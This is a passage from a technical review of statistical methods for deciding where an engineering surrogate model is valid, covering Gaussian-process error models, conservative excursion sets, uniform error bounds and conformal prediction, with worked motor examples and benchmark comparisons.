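| Rosenbrock | 4 | 98.1% | 98.3% | 55.4% | 75.4% |
| Rosenbrock | 8 | 98.0% | 97.2% | 53.3% | 73.7% |

Precision is almost the same for both strategies, but random sampling has higher recall in five of the six cases, by about 18 to 25 percentage points in four of them. With two inputs, random sampling finds 93% of the valid region, while the adaptive method finds about 75% and 68%. $U$ also has lower recall with two inputs, at 75.5% on Michalewicz and 66.1% on Rosenbrock.

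The cause is probably limited exploration, since runs near the boundary leave $\sigma$ large elsewhere. Consider an input deep inside the valid region, with a predicted discrepancy of zero and a standard deviation of 0.7 times the tolerance. It has a 15% probability of being invalid, so the rule rejects it, although a single run there would probably be enough to accept it. With $\omega = 0.2\xi$, its acquisition score is 9%. An input on the predicted boundary with a standard deviation of only 0.2 times the tolerance scores 16%, so it gets the run.

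A rough cost comparison shows how much this matters. A risk level of 10% implies that a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection. With precision $P$ and recall $R$, the cost of all mistakes, divided by the number of valid points, is

$$9R\,\frac{1-P}{P} + (1-R).$$

Applying this formula to the average results gives the following costs, where lower is better.

| Function | Inputs | Mean rule, ψ | Mean rule, random | α = 10%, ψ | α = 10%, random |
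|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michalewicz | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Michalewicz | 4 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Michalewicz | 8 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rosenbrock | 2 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Rosenbrock | 8 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Adaptive sampling is better than random sampling in every case under the mean rule, which its score assumes. Random sampling is better under the quantile rule in five cases and only slightly worse in the sixth. Random sampling with the quantile rule is the best or nearly the best of the four combinations in every case. A boundary-seeking method therefore may not save runs for an engineer who intends to use a strict rule.

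### Matching the runs to the rule

One remedy is to use the same costs in the acquisition function as in the acceptance rule. The expected cost of the better decision at an input is the smaller of $p\,c_{FA}$ and $(1-p)\,c_{FR}$. If a false acceptance costs 9 and a false rejection 1, this expected cost is highest at $p = 10\%$, where it equals 0.9, and falls to 0.5 at $p = 50\%$. The input deep inside the valid region, with its 15% probability of invalidity, would score 0.85 and come before the input on the predicted boundary. The runs would therefore go to the edge of the accepted region instead of the validity boundary. Lämmle and colleagues (2024) did not test such a score.

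Zanette and colleagues take a related approach for problems with one threshold. For each candidate, they calculate the expected size of the accepted region after a run there, and they choose the candidate with the greatest expected gain. The new standard deviation does not depend on the result of the run, and the new mean depends on it linearly, so a formula gives the probability that each input will pass the rule, without simulation.

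If the prior already accepts every input, no run can enlarge the region, and a method that uses this score alone may keep sampling where the function is highest. Zanette and colleagues therefore add a minimum score proportional to $\sigma$, so that the method eventually samples neglected places. They compared this method with straddle and the method of Gotovos and colleagues on two mathematical functions, 25 times each, and judged all three by the strict rule. Their method had the highest F1-score on both functions. It started from a point known to be above the threshold and expanded outwards, while the other two scattered their early runs across the domain.

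Expanding an accepted region in this way is a sensible use of a small number of runs when the surrogate is valid over most of its domain, but it may reach a separate valid region late or not at all. Random or evenly spread runs are a simpler alternative. An engineer can also mix the two approaches, for example by using every third run for exploration.

### Where the candidates come from

An acquisition function can choose only from the candidates it is given. Lämmle and colleagues spread the candidates evenly, while AK-MCS draws them from the distribution of inputs expected in use. For a car's motor, AK-MCS would put most candidates at ordinary speeds and loads. This saves runs in conditions that rarely occur, but it can fail badly when the dangerous conditions are rare.

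In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2025) tried training only on candidates from the expected distribution, for failures with probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,300, but could not get reasonable results. The initial training data covered only common conditions, and the later runs did not correct the model. Booth and Renganathan recommend some runs at the edges of the domain, even if such inputs are improbable.

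Their own method first searches for the boundary over the whole domain. They noticed that this search soon stops helping. On a function with two inputs and a budget of 150 runs, the estimated failure probability hardly changed after the first 100. They therefore check the estimate after every tenth run, using the same large random sample of $M$ inputs each time. If the estimated failure probability is $\hat{q}$, they end the search when two successive changes are both smaller than

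$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{q}(1-\hat{q})}{M}},$$

which is the error that would come from the random sample even with a perfect model. They also require at least ten observed failures, since an estimate that stays at zero would otherwise appear to have settled.

The remaining runs go to the sampled inputs whose classification is most uncertain. Booth and Renganathan measure this uncertainty by the entropy, $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the input's probability of failure. The entropy is highest at $p = 50\%$. They tested this two-stage method on four functions, with 30 repeats on each. It was more accurate than using every run for the boundary search on three of the functions, and about equally accurate on the simplest. In a simulation of air flow around a wing with seven inputs and a limit of 500 runs, the boundary search stopped after 180 runs in one trial and 160 in another. The final estimates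 of the failure probability were 0.000337 and 0.000343.

An engineer with a fixed list of operating points to approve could use the second stage to pick the most doubtful ones and run the reference there. If the reference is a simulation without noise, one run shows whether the surrogate is valid at that point. One run is not enough on a test bench, because the measurements are noisy. Booth and Renganathan say that noisy simulators need different strategies, including repeated runs.

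### Batches, constraints and variable hardware

In the 2024 method, the engineer chooses one run, waits for the result and refits the model. Physical tests are rarely run this way. For example, a laboratory may book a test bench for a day and want a list of operating points in advance. In their 2026 paper, Lämmle and colleagues extend the method to propose points in batches.

Taking the five best candidates would be wasteful, because they are often neighbours and would give nearly the same information. The error model's standard deviation depends only on where the runs are, so a simple solution is to choose the first point, update $\sigma$ as though the run had taken place, leave the predicted discrepancy unchanged, and score the candidates again. In the motor example, with $\omega = 0.6$ °C, a planned run at speed 7 lowers the score at speed 6.5 from 47% to 13%. The score at speed 5 stays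 at about 47%, so the second run would go there or nearby. *Parallel active learning reliability analysis* instead derives a formula for the expected reduction in error from a whole batch. Running in batches need not reduce accuracy much. Booth and Renganathan did all their second-stage runs at once and found no benefit from smaller batches with refitting in between.

The 2026 method also allows nonlinear constraints on the inputs. These matter for a motor because its operating range is not a rectangle. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by rotational speed, so a motor limited to 50 kW can deliver about 95 newton-metres at 5,000 rpm but only 48 at 10,000 rpm. An acquisition function that ignored this limit would often select tests that the motor cannot perform, since $\sigma$ tends to be largest in the corners of the domain.

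Another change concerns scatter between nominally identical parts. Lämmle and colleagues use decision theory to derive two misclassification-based acquisition functions, one for mean-based validation and one for quantile-based validation. The two can select different runs. If the surrogate matches the average motor well at an operating point but the motors vary a lot, mean-based validation may need no more tests there, while the 95th percentile is still uncertain.

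They compare the method with alternatives on several analytical and engineering problems, then validate a temperature model for an electric motor, which they present as evidence that the method is efficient in a complex case. The motor is a more demanding test than the 2024 benchmarks, which used mathematical functions or existing data sets, because it applies the method to the kind of engineering model that needs expensive validation runs.

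Scatter whose shape changes with the input is hard to model using a Gaussian process with normal noise. *AL-SPCE* (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model for simulators whose results vary between runs at the same input, such as epidemic simulations. It adds an artificial random input to a polynomial, which lets the model reproduce skewed or double-peaked scatter without repeated runs at the same input. Active learning then adds runs where the model is uncertain and the result matters for the failure probability. In three case studies, including a wind turbine for which only operating data were available, this method needed fewer runs than earlier surrogate-based methods to reach similar accuracy. It was designed to estimate a single failure probability, whereas a validity map would need the scatter to be right at every input near the boundary.

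## Guarantees that hold over a whole region

The acceptance rules described so far apply to each input separately. If 100 independent points each have a 95% chance of being valid, the chance that all of them are valid is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Accepting each point at 95% confidence therefore doesn't give 95% confidence that the whole accepted region is valid. A claim about the whole region requires the joint distribution of the discrepancies.

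### Pointwise and simultaneous confidence

Neighbouring inputs have similar discrepancies, so the points are far from independent. If all 100 were perfectly correlated, they would be valid or invalid together, and the chance that all are valid would be 95%. The true figure lies between these extremes and depends mainly on how many length-scales the region spans. Suppose the points are spread over ten length-scales, their correlations follow the squared exponential kernel, and each prediction is 1.645 standard deviations inside the same edge of the tolerance. The chance that all 100 are valid is then roughly 60%. Placing 1,000 points in the same interval would hardly change that chance.

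An engineer needs this stronger guarantee, simultaneous confidence, when a single breach of the tolerance anywhere is unacceptable. It also matters when an optimiser will search the accepted region, because optimisers often end up where the surrogate's error makes a design look better than it is. If the surrogate will run only at 20 fixed operating points, the guarantee needs to cover only those 20. If each breach does a certain amount of harm and the harms add up, the pointwise rule is the right one, because the expected total depends only on the individual probabilities.

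A weaker guarantee limits the fraction of the accepted region that is invalid. Sorokin and Rao (2023), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, use pointwise misclassification probabilities to put an interval around a system's overall failure probability. Similarly, if the probability of invalidity averages 0.5% over the accepted region, Markov's inequality gives at most a 5% chance that more than a tenth of the region is invalid. This calculation can be done without the correlations between points, but it does not show where the invalid part is.

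### Conservative regions

An excursion set is the set of inputs where an unknown function is above or below a threshold. Bolin and Lindgren (2012), in *Excursion and contour uncertainty regions for latent Gaussian models*, look for the largest region that lies entirely inside such a set with a chosen probability. Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, call such a region a conservative estimate and choose further runs to enlarge it.

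Their method starts from the coverage function, the probability that each input belongs to the true set. For a surrogate, this is one minus the probability of invalidity, $1-p(x)$. The inputs where it reaches a level $\rho$ form a Vorob'ev quantile:

$$Q_\rho = \{x \in X : 1-p(x) \ge \rho\}.$$

This is the region that the quantile rule accepts at risk level $1-\rho$. Raising $\rho$ shrinks the region, and each smaller region lies inside the larger ones.

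We can choose $\rho$ to match the expected size of the valid region, which is the coverage function summed over the domain. The quantile whose size is closest to this value is called the Vorob'ev expectation. It has the smallest expected misclassified volume of all regions of the same size, but it treats false acceptances and false rejections alike.

A conservative estimate instead uses the lowest $\rho$ that satisfies

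$$P(Q_\rho \subseteq V) \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable probability of at least one false acceptance anywhere in the region. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and 100 grid points, the search can start with $\rho$ between 0.95 and 0.9995. Below 0.95, the region could include a point that fails the requirement by itself. At 0.9995, each point has at most a 0.05% chance of being invalid, so the chances for 100 points add up to at most 5% whatever the correlations. This upper limit is the Bonferroni correction.

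Each step of the search calculates the joint probability at the midpoint of the interval, then keeps the upper half if the probability is below 95% and the lower half otherwise. Ten halvings determine $\rho$ to within 0.00005. The result is the largest Vorob'ev quantile with a joint probability of at least 95%, though a region of some other shape might be larger.

The Bonferroni correction alone would avoid calculating joint probabilities, but it becomes stricter as the grid gets finer. With 100 points, each prediction must be about 3.3 standard deviations inside the tolerance. This rises to 3.9 with 1,000 points and 5.3 with a million, even though the surrogate is the same.

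### Calculating the joint probability

Suppose a candidate region contains $n$ grid points. The probability that all of them are valid is

$$P(-\xi \le d(x_1) \le \xi,\; \ldots,\; -\xi \le d(x_n) \le \xi),$$

an integral of an $n$-dimensional normal distribution over a box. No simple formula exists for this in general. The easiest approach is to draw many random functions from the error model and count how many stay within tolerance at every point. Bolin and Lindgren check their regions this way with 50,000 draws.

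For the main calculation, Bolin and Lindgren add points in order of decreasing coverage and update the joint probability after each one. A single pass then gives the highest joint confidence at which each input still belongs to the region. *Calculating probabilistic excursion sets and related quantities using excursions* (Bolin and Lindgren, 2016) describes the software they later released for this method.

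Standard numerical integration works well for up to about 100 points, according to Azzimonti and Ginsbourger (2017), in *Estimating orthant probabilities of high dimensional Gaussian vectors*. Their own method is for more than 1,000. It selects a small group of points that are likely to cross the threshold and calculates accurately the probability $p_q$ that at least one of them does. Random sampling then estimates $R_q$, the probability that some other point crosses the threshold when none of the selected points do. The total probability of a crossing is

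$$p_q + (1-p_q)R_q.$$

Sampling the selected points is slow because the algorithm has to discard every draw in which any of them crosses the threshold, so it reuses each successful draw for several draws of the remaining points. The published method handles a single threshold and would need to be adapted for a tolerance with two edges.

Memory can be a tighter limit than computing time. A grid with 20 values for each of four inputs has 160,000 points, and its covariance matrix would take about 200 gigabytes. Travelletti, Ginsbourger and Linde (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Experimental Design for Large-Scale Linear Inverse Problems*, avoid storing such a matrix by recalculating the parts they need. With eight inputs, as in the largest benchmarks of Lämmle and colleagues, no practical grid is fine enough, so the engineer has to use scattered points, and the guarantee doesn't cover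 the gaps between them.

### How false rejections grow

Azzimonti and colleagues illustrate the drawback of the guarantee with a function of one input, drawn from a Gaussian process and evaluated at ten points. The target is the set of inputs where the function is at least 1. They drew 100 functions from the fitted model and compared four regions with the true set for each draw.

| Region | Level ρ | False acceptances (share of domain) | False rejections (share of domain) | Probability that the whole region is correct |
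|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vorob'ev expectation | 0.393 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 2% |
| Vorob'ev median | 0.5 | 3.5% | 6.1% | 7% |
| Pointwise 95% | 0.95 | 0.06% | 16.8% | 87% |
| Conservative 95% | 0.987 | 0.01% | 18.7% | 95% |

The pointwise 95% region was entirely correct in only 87% of the draws. Raising that to 95% required lowering the pointwise risk level from 5% to 1.3%. False rejections were then about three and a half times as large as for the Vorob'ev expectation, but most of that increase came from moving to the pointwise 95% rule. Lowering the risk level further added only about two percentage points, partly because the domain is little more than three length-scales long. The gap would be wider in a larger domain.

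They also applied the method to plutonium oxide storage, using a slow simulation that calculates how close the material is to a nuclear chain reaction. The two inputs were the density of the material and the thickness of the surrounding water, and 88% of the domain was safe. They started with 15 runs and added 60 more in batches of three. Their best strategy was to choose the runs expected to leave the smallest volume of safe inputs outside the conservative region. The median volume left outside was 27% lower than with a strategy that reduced the error model's variance everywhere.

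This strategy places some runs well inside the region and others near its boundary, which addresses the low recall of boundary-seeking methods under a strict acceptance rule.

With more inputs, a conservative region can become too small to be useful. Azzimonti and colleagues started a five-input benchmark with 6 runs and added 120, but the expected volume of false rejections was still about a thousand times the volume of the accepted region. The domain was five length-scales wide in each direction, so it contained 3,125 cells one length-scale wide, far more than 126 runs can cover. The target was also rare, since the prior gave each point only a 16% chance of belonging to it. A surrogate that is valid over most of its domain would be easier to validate.

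A conservative region can be small because the surrogate is poor or because there are too few runs. Bolin and Lindgren tell these cases apart by also calculating the region that is entirely on the other side of the threshold. They mapped air pollution in northern Italy on one day in January 2006, using measurements from 24 stations. The areas above the legal limit with 90% joint confidence and those below it with the same confidence together covered only a small part of the map. An engineer can similarly divide a domain into valid, invalid and undecided parts. More runs can shrink the undecided part, but a better surrogate is needed to shrink the invalid part.

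### Uniform error bounds

A uniform error bound is a margin around the predicted discrepancy that holds at every input at once. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, derive one for controllers that rely on a learned model of a machine. Under their assumptions, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

$$|d(x)-\mu(x)| \le \sqrt{\beta(\tau)}\,\sigma(x)+\gamma(\tau) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

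The proof covers the domain with an imaginary grid, where $\tau$ is the greatest distance from any input to the nearest grid point. If the grid has $M(\tau)$ points, a Bonferroni correction gives

$$\beta(\tau)=2\ln\frac{M(\tau)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second term covers the gaps between grid points:

$$\gamma(\tau)=(L_\mu+L_d)\,\tau+\sqrt{\beta(\tau)}\,\omega(\tau).$$

Here $L_\mu$ and $L_d$ are Lipschitz constants, limits on how steeply the predicted and true discrepancies can change, and $\omega(\tau)$ limits how much $\sigma$ can change over a distance $\tau$. An analyst can calculate $L_\mu$ and $\omega$ from the kernel and the runs, but has to supply $L_d$.

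Take the original motor example, with a prior standard deviation of 5 °C, over speeds from 0 to 10,000 rpm. Assume that the discrepancy changes by at most 25 °C per thousand rpm, and set $\varepsilon$ to 5%.

| Grid distance τ (rpm) | √β | γ (°C) | Error bound at speed 2 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.00001 | 6.9 | below 0.1 | 3.4 |

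A finer grid quickly makes $\gamma$ negligible, while $\sqrt{\beta}$ grows slowly. A rough guess for $L_d$ therefore does little harm as long as it is not too small. The drawback is that the bound multiplies the standard deviation by about six.

The surrogate is valid wherever $|\mu|$ plus the bound is at most the tolerance. With the third row of the table, this sum is 4.2 °C at speed 2, which is within the 5 °C tolerance, so the engineer can accept the surrogate there. The sum is 8.7 °C at speed 2.5 and 7.1 °C at speed 3, so the engineer has to reject the surrogate at both speeds, although their individual probabilities of invalidity are only 0.9% and 1.7%.

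In an example with two inputs, Lederer and colleagues use a grid distance of $10^{-8}$ and a failure probability of 1%, which makes the multiplier about 9.6. They describe the resulting safety bound as rather conservative. One reason is that the Bonferroni correction ignores the correlation between neighbouring points, which is almost perfect on such a fine grid.

A conservative region uses those correlations, so it is usually larger than the region a uniform bound gives at the same joint confidence. But a uniform bound also covers the gaps between grid points, and it does not depend on the tolerance, so an engineer can change the tolerance after seeing the results without weakening the guarantee.

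Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, add a way to plan the runs. If $n$ runs lie within a distance $r$ of an input, and the kernel depends only on distance and falls as distance grows, then

$$\sigma^2(x) \le k(0)-\frac{k(r)^2}{k(0)+\sigma_e^2/n}.$$

With a multiplier of about six and a tolerance of 5 °C, the motor's error model needs a standard deviation below about 0.8 °C even where the predicted discrepancy is zero. According to this formula, 40 runs are enough, with at least one within 126 rpm of every speed. The formula leaves out all runs farther away, so it greatly overstates the number needed. Runs every 1,000 rpm bring the standard deviation midway between them down to about 0.7 °C.

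### A one-dimensional test

Lämmle and colleagues applied the 2019 bound to a known discrepancy,

$$d(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}e^x\sin(8x-2),$$

for inputs between 0 and 1. The tolerance was 1 and the noise standard deviation 0.05, so the surrogate was invalid only between about 0.79 and 0.92. They started with 10 runs, added up to 500 near the validity boundary, and compared the uniform bound with the error model's ordinary 90% interval.

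The uniform bound was always far above the true error, even though Lämmle and colleagues calculated it with the exact Lipschitz constants. Using the estimates an analyst would have in practice made the bound even more pessimistic when there were few runs. The 90% interval was much closer to the true error but sometimes too narrow. Some misses are expected, because a pointwise 90% interval should miss the truth at about 10% of inputs on average. Lämmle and colleagues concluded that the ordinary intervals were reliable in most cases, and they did not use the uniform bound to select the accepted region in their benchmarks.

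### Kernel-norm bounds

Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a machine through experiments while trying to avoid dangerous settings. Its guarantees usually come from bounds by Srinivas and colleagues (2012) or Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017). These bounds treat the unknown function as fixed rather than as a random draw from a Gaussian process. They assume that the function belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from the kernel, and that its norm in this space is at most a known number $B$. Functions that are taller or vary more rapidly have larger norms.

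Without measurement noise, the error of the prediction is at most $B\sigma(x)$ at every input, with certainty. Noise adds a second term, and the multiplier of $\sigma(x)$ becomes roughly

$$B+\sqrt{2\left(\Gamma_n+1+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)}.$$

The maximum information gain, $\Gamma_n$, measures how much the $n$ most informative runs could reveal about the function.

In the motor example, a bell-shaped discrepancy 10 °C high and as wide as the kernel has a norm of 2. Two runs have a maximum information gain of about 4.6, so with $\varepsilon = 5\%$ the multiplier is about 6.1, close to the one from the 2019 bound. Nine such bumps spaced far apart would together have a norm of 6 and raise the multiplier to about 10. A bump less than about 0.7 times as wide as the kernel has an infinite norm, so no value of $B$ would cover it.

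Lederer and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers fewer functions as the kernel gets smoother. They also object that the constants are very hard to calculate, so engineers typically use rules of thumb instead. An algorithm that sets the multiplier to 2 or 3 by habit may perform well, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Which assumptions an engineer can check

All these guarantees are conditional on assumptions about a function that the engineer has seen at only a few inputs.

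| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What the engineer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative region | The discrepancy is a draw from the fitted Gaussian process | Agreement between predictions and fresh runs |
| Uniform bound | The same, plus normal noise and a limit on the discrepancy's slope | Noise, from repeated readings; whether observed slopes exceed the limit |
| Kernel-norm bound | The discrepancy's norm is at most B, and large noise values are rare | Noise, from repeated readings; whether the runs require a norm above B |

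The checks on the slope and the norm can show that an assumed limit is too low, but not that it is high enough. The two motor readings imply an average slope of about 3 °C per thousand rpm, so a limit of 2 would be doubtful after allowing for noise. A limit of 25 is consistent with the readings, but the slope could still exceed it between two runs. If the readings were exact, no function with a norm below about 0.9 could pass through them, but the true norm could be much higher.

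Physical knowledge sometimes provides a slope limit. When it does not, Lederer and colleagues derive one from the Gaussian process itself. In their example, the derived limit was 10 to 100 times too large, but this hardly mattered because the grid was so fine. If the kernel is wrong, a limit derived this way is also wrong, so it is not independent evidence.

The uniform bound cannot apply to tree-based surrogates, such as those in the benchmarks of Lämmle and colleagues, because the discrepancies of these surrogates have jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant.

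### Unknown kernel parameters

The formulas above also assume that the length-scale, prior standard deviation and noise level are known. Azzimonti and colleagues estimate them by maximum likelihood and treat the estimates as exact. They acknowledge that a region may not be conservative if the Gaussian process is unreliable, and they suggest comparing results at 95%, 99% and 99.5% confidence.

Bolin and Lindgren compare this approach with two others. One corrects the limits of the integral so that each input's individual probability accounts for the uncertain parameters. The other calculates the joint probability for several plausible sets of parameters and averages the results. Averaging was the most accurate in simulations with 1,000 measurements, and the correction, which takes less computation, did well at high confidence levels. Surrogate validation often uses fewer than 100 runs, which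 leaves the parameters much less certain.

*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) extends uniform bounds to the case where the kernel parameters are unknown. The method calculates a confidence region for the parameters and derives an error bound that accounts for every value in that region. The user does not have to specify limits for the parameters in advance. In regression benchmarks, the bound outperformed those from standard and fully Bayesian Gaussian processes.

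Allowing for several length-scales can widen a bound considerably. In the motor example, the standard deviation at speed 5 is more than twice as large with a length-scale of 1 as with a length-scale of 3. Two runs cannot rule out either length-scale, so a bound that covers both must account for the larger standard deviation. Even this bound assumes that the kernel has the right general form, and if it doesn't, any of these guarantees can fail.

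### Worst-case bounds without probability

Conformal prediction avoids the Gaussian-process assumption but still gives a probabilistic guarantee. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, instead searches for the largest error a surrogate makes anywhere in its domain. The method trains a surrogate, such as a neural network, to minimise its largest error. It then uses global optimisation to find the input where the error is greatest, adds that input to the training data and repeats the process. The largest error found in the final search becomes the bound, and if it is within the tolerance, the surrogate is valid everywhere.

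To obtain a bound that varies across the domain, Bemporad fits a second, positive function $e(x)$ to the size of the errors. A further search finds the largest ratio of the true error to this function,

$$\kappa = \max_{x\in X}\frac{|f_R(x)-f_S(x)|}{e(x)}.$$

The error is then at most $\kappa e(x)$ at every input, and an engineer can accept the surrogate wherever this is within the tolerance.

The guarantee holds only if the search finds the true maximum. Bemporad proves that, if both functions have Lipschitz constants, a suitable search will come within any chosen distance of that maximum after enough steps, but the number of steps can be very large. Suppose the motor's discrepancy changes by at most 25 °C per thousand rpm. Using that limit alone, guaranteeing the maximum to within 0.5 °C requires a run within 20 rpm of every speed, which takes 250 runs. With four inputs of the same range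 and steepness, a regular grid would need more than 60 billion runs.

The method therefore suits a reference that is quick to evaluate and free of noise. One of Bemporad's applications replaces a control law, which a computer can evaluate as often as needed, with a simpler function that runs faster inside the controller. The method is impractical for a test bench. With only a few dozen noisy runs, an engineer has to assume something about how the discrepancy behaves between those runs to make a claim about the rest of the domain.

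## Conformal prediction as an alternative to Gaussian-process intervals

Conformal prediction estimates how wrong a surrogate could be from its errors on a set of test runs. It assumes that the engineer chose those runs in the same random way as the inputs the surrogate will later be used on, but it needs no kernel and no assumption about how the discrepancy behaves between runs. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes conformal prediction as a correction that adds a statistical guarantee to an uncertainty estimate that had none. The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, which makes it awkward for deciding where a surrogate is valid.

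### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version of conformal prediction splits the data into a training set for building the surrogate and a calibration set for measuring its errors. Suppose an engineer wants intervals that contain 90% of new temperature readings from a motor. The engineer picks 99 operating points at random, measures the temperature at each, and records the residual, which is the absolute difference between the reading and the surrogate's output. The 90th smallest residual becomes the half-width of the interval. If it is 6 °C, the interval at every new operating point is the surrogate's output plus or minus 6 °C.

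This works because a new residual, drawn in the same way, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. *Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) gives a short proof of the general rule. For coverage $c$ and $n$ calibration residuals, the half-width is the residual of rank

$$r = \lceil c\,(n+1) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $r$ is larger than $n$, the interval is infinite. An engineer therefore needs at least 9 calibration runs for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

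The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, use a known formula for how much the coverage varies between sets. With 99 residuals and a 90% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points, so intervals from one calibration set might cover 86% of new readings and those from another 93%.

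The interval also includes the sensor noise in the next reading, whereas validity depends on the noise-free discrepancy. If the surrogate is exactly right but the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 3 °C, the half-width will be about 4.9 °C no matter how many runs the engineer makes. With a tolerance of 4 °C, the engineer would reject a perfect surrogate.

### Accepting everywhere or nowhere

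Lämmle and colleagues accept the surrogate wherever both ends of the conformal interval are within the tolerance ξ of its output. Split conformal prediction gives every interval the same half-width, so the engineer only has to compare that half-width with ξ. If the half-width is 6 °C, the engineer accepts the surrogate everywhere at a tolerance of 8 °C and rejects it everywhere at a tolerance of 5 °C.

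The procedure is equivalent to counting how many of the 99 residuals are within tolerance and accepting the whole domain if at least 90 are. This is a reasonable test of whether the surrogate is valid over most of its domain, but it can't show where the surrogate is valid.

### Normalised scores

To get intervals of varying width, the engineer needs a second model $u(x)$ that predicts the size of the surrogate's error at each input. Each residual is divided by this prediction to give a score,

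$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - f_S(x_i)|}{u(x_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is here the reference reading itself. If $q$ is the 90th smallest of 99 scores, the interval at a new input is $f_S(x) \pm q\,u(x)$, and the engineer accepts the surrogate wherever $q\,u(x) \le \xi$.

Suppose $u$ is 1 °C at low load and 4 °C at high load, and $q$ is 2. The half-widths are then 2 °C and 8 °C, so with a tolerance of 5 °C the engineer accepts the surrogate at low load and rejects it at high load. Doubling $u$ everywhere would halve $q$ and leave the map unchanged, so only the relative sizes of $u$ matter. The engineer must fit $u$ without using the calibration runs. A poor $u$ makes the map less useful but does not affect the 90% coverage.

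### Coverage at every input

Average coverage of 90% could mean perfect coverage over nine-tenths of the domain and none over the rest. An engineer would prefer 90% coverage at each input. Lämmle and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Barber, Candès and colleagues that this is impossible without assumptions about the data. A random sample almost never contains the exact input being predicted, and without assumptions the response there could be anything, so only an infinitely wide interval would be safe.

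*Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) notes the same limit and lists some partial remedies. An analyst can choose a score that happens to give even coverage in practice, add assumptions, or guarantee coverage within each of several classes. For a motor, the last option could mean calibrating separately at low and high load, with a full set of calibration runs for each.

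The average guarantee still limits false acceptances. If the reading at an accepted input is out of tolerance, it must also be outside the interval, which happens for at most 10% of new inputs. So at most 10% of all inputs can be both accepted and out of tolerance. This limit is weak when the accepted region is small. If the engineer accepts only 20% of the domain, up to half of that region could be out of tolerance.

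Locally valid methods give more weight to calibration runs near the new input to bring coverage closer to holding at each input, but they need enough runs nearby. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026), which studies one such method, sets the threshold to infinity when the local window contains no calibration points. Nearby runs quickly become scarce as the number of input variables grows. With eight variables, a window half as wide as the domain in every direction contains 1/256 of the domain's volume. About two of 480 evenly spread runs would fall inside it, and 90% coverage needs at least nine.

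### The comparison with eight inputs

Lämmle and colleagues first compared the methods on a surrogate with a single input. The conformal methods had 100 calibration runs and the Gaussian-process error model had 14, four of them chosen adaptively. The error model found the valid region accurately. Of the conformal methods, the normalised one found only a small part of the region and the locally valid one found some parts.

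They then ran each method 480 times on the eight-input versions of their trained-model benchmark, at a confidence level of 90%. The last row below comes from the same paper's test of random sampling.

| Method | Precision, Michalewicz | Recall, Michalewicz | Precision, Rosenbrock | Recall, Rosenbrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 24.9% | 25.0% | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Normalised conformal | 90.2% | 33.4% | 93.0% | 43.2% |
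| Locally valid conformal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian process, adaptive runs | 94.0% | 64.8% | 98.0% | 53.3% |
| Gaussian process, random runs | 93.9% | 63.3% | 97.2% | 73.7% |

The locally valid method's intervals were infinite in most cases, so it accepted practically nothing. The benchmark evidently counts that as zero precision, so the zeros do not mean that the method accepted only invalid points. The same convention explains the odd figures for split conformal prediction. Accepting the whole domain for one of the four surrogates and nothing for the other three would give its recall of 25%. The reported standard error of 6.9 points also matches 40 all-or-nothing results, from four surrogates validated ten times each. Where split conformal prediction accepted a surrogate, more than 98% of the points must have been valid.

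Normalised conformal prediction is therefore the only serious alternative to the Gaussian process in the table. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the formula used earlier to compare the sampling strategies gives it a penalty of 0.86 on Rosenbrock and 0.99 on Michalewicz. The penalty is 1 for rejecting everything, and 0.56 and 0.72 for the Gaussian process with adaptive runs.

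The Gaussian process chose its own runs, while the conformal methods received uniformly drawn ones. This difference doesn't fully explain the Gaussian process's lead, because it stays well ahead with random runs too, as the last row of the table shows.

A better objection is that the benchmark suits a Gaussian process. Both references are smooth mathematical functions, although the discrepancies were not all smooth because two of the four surrogates were built from decision trees. The noise is normal with constant variance, as the error model assumes. Engineers turn to conformal prediction because they doubt such assumptions, and this benchmark does not test what happens when the assumptions fail. Lämmle and colleagues acknowledge that conformal methods apply more widely, for example when the noise varies across the domain.

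The normalised method also ignores the sign of the error, which the error model uses. An engineer can avoid this handicap by applying conformal prediction to the error model itself.

### Conformalised Gaussian processes

For a reference without noise, the engineer can fit the error model as usual, make 99 fresh runs at random inputs, and calculate the score

$$s_i = \frac{|d(x_i)-\mu(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i)}$$

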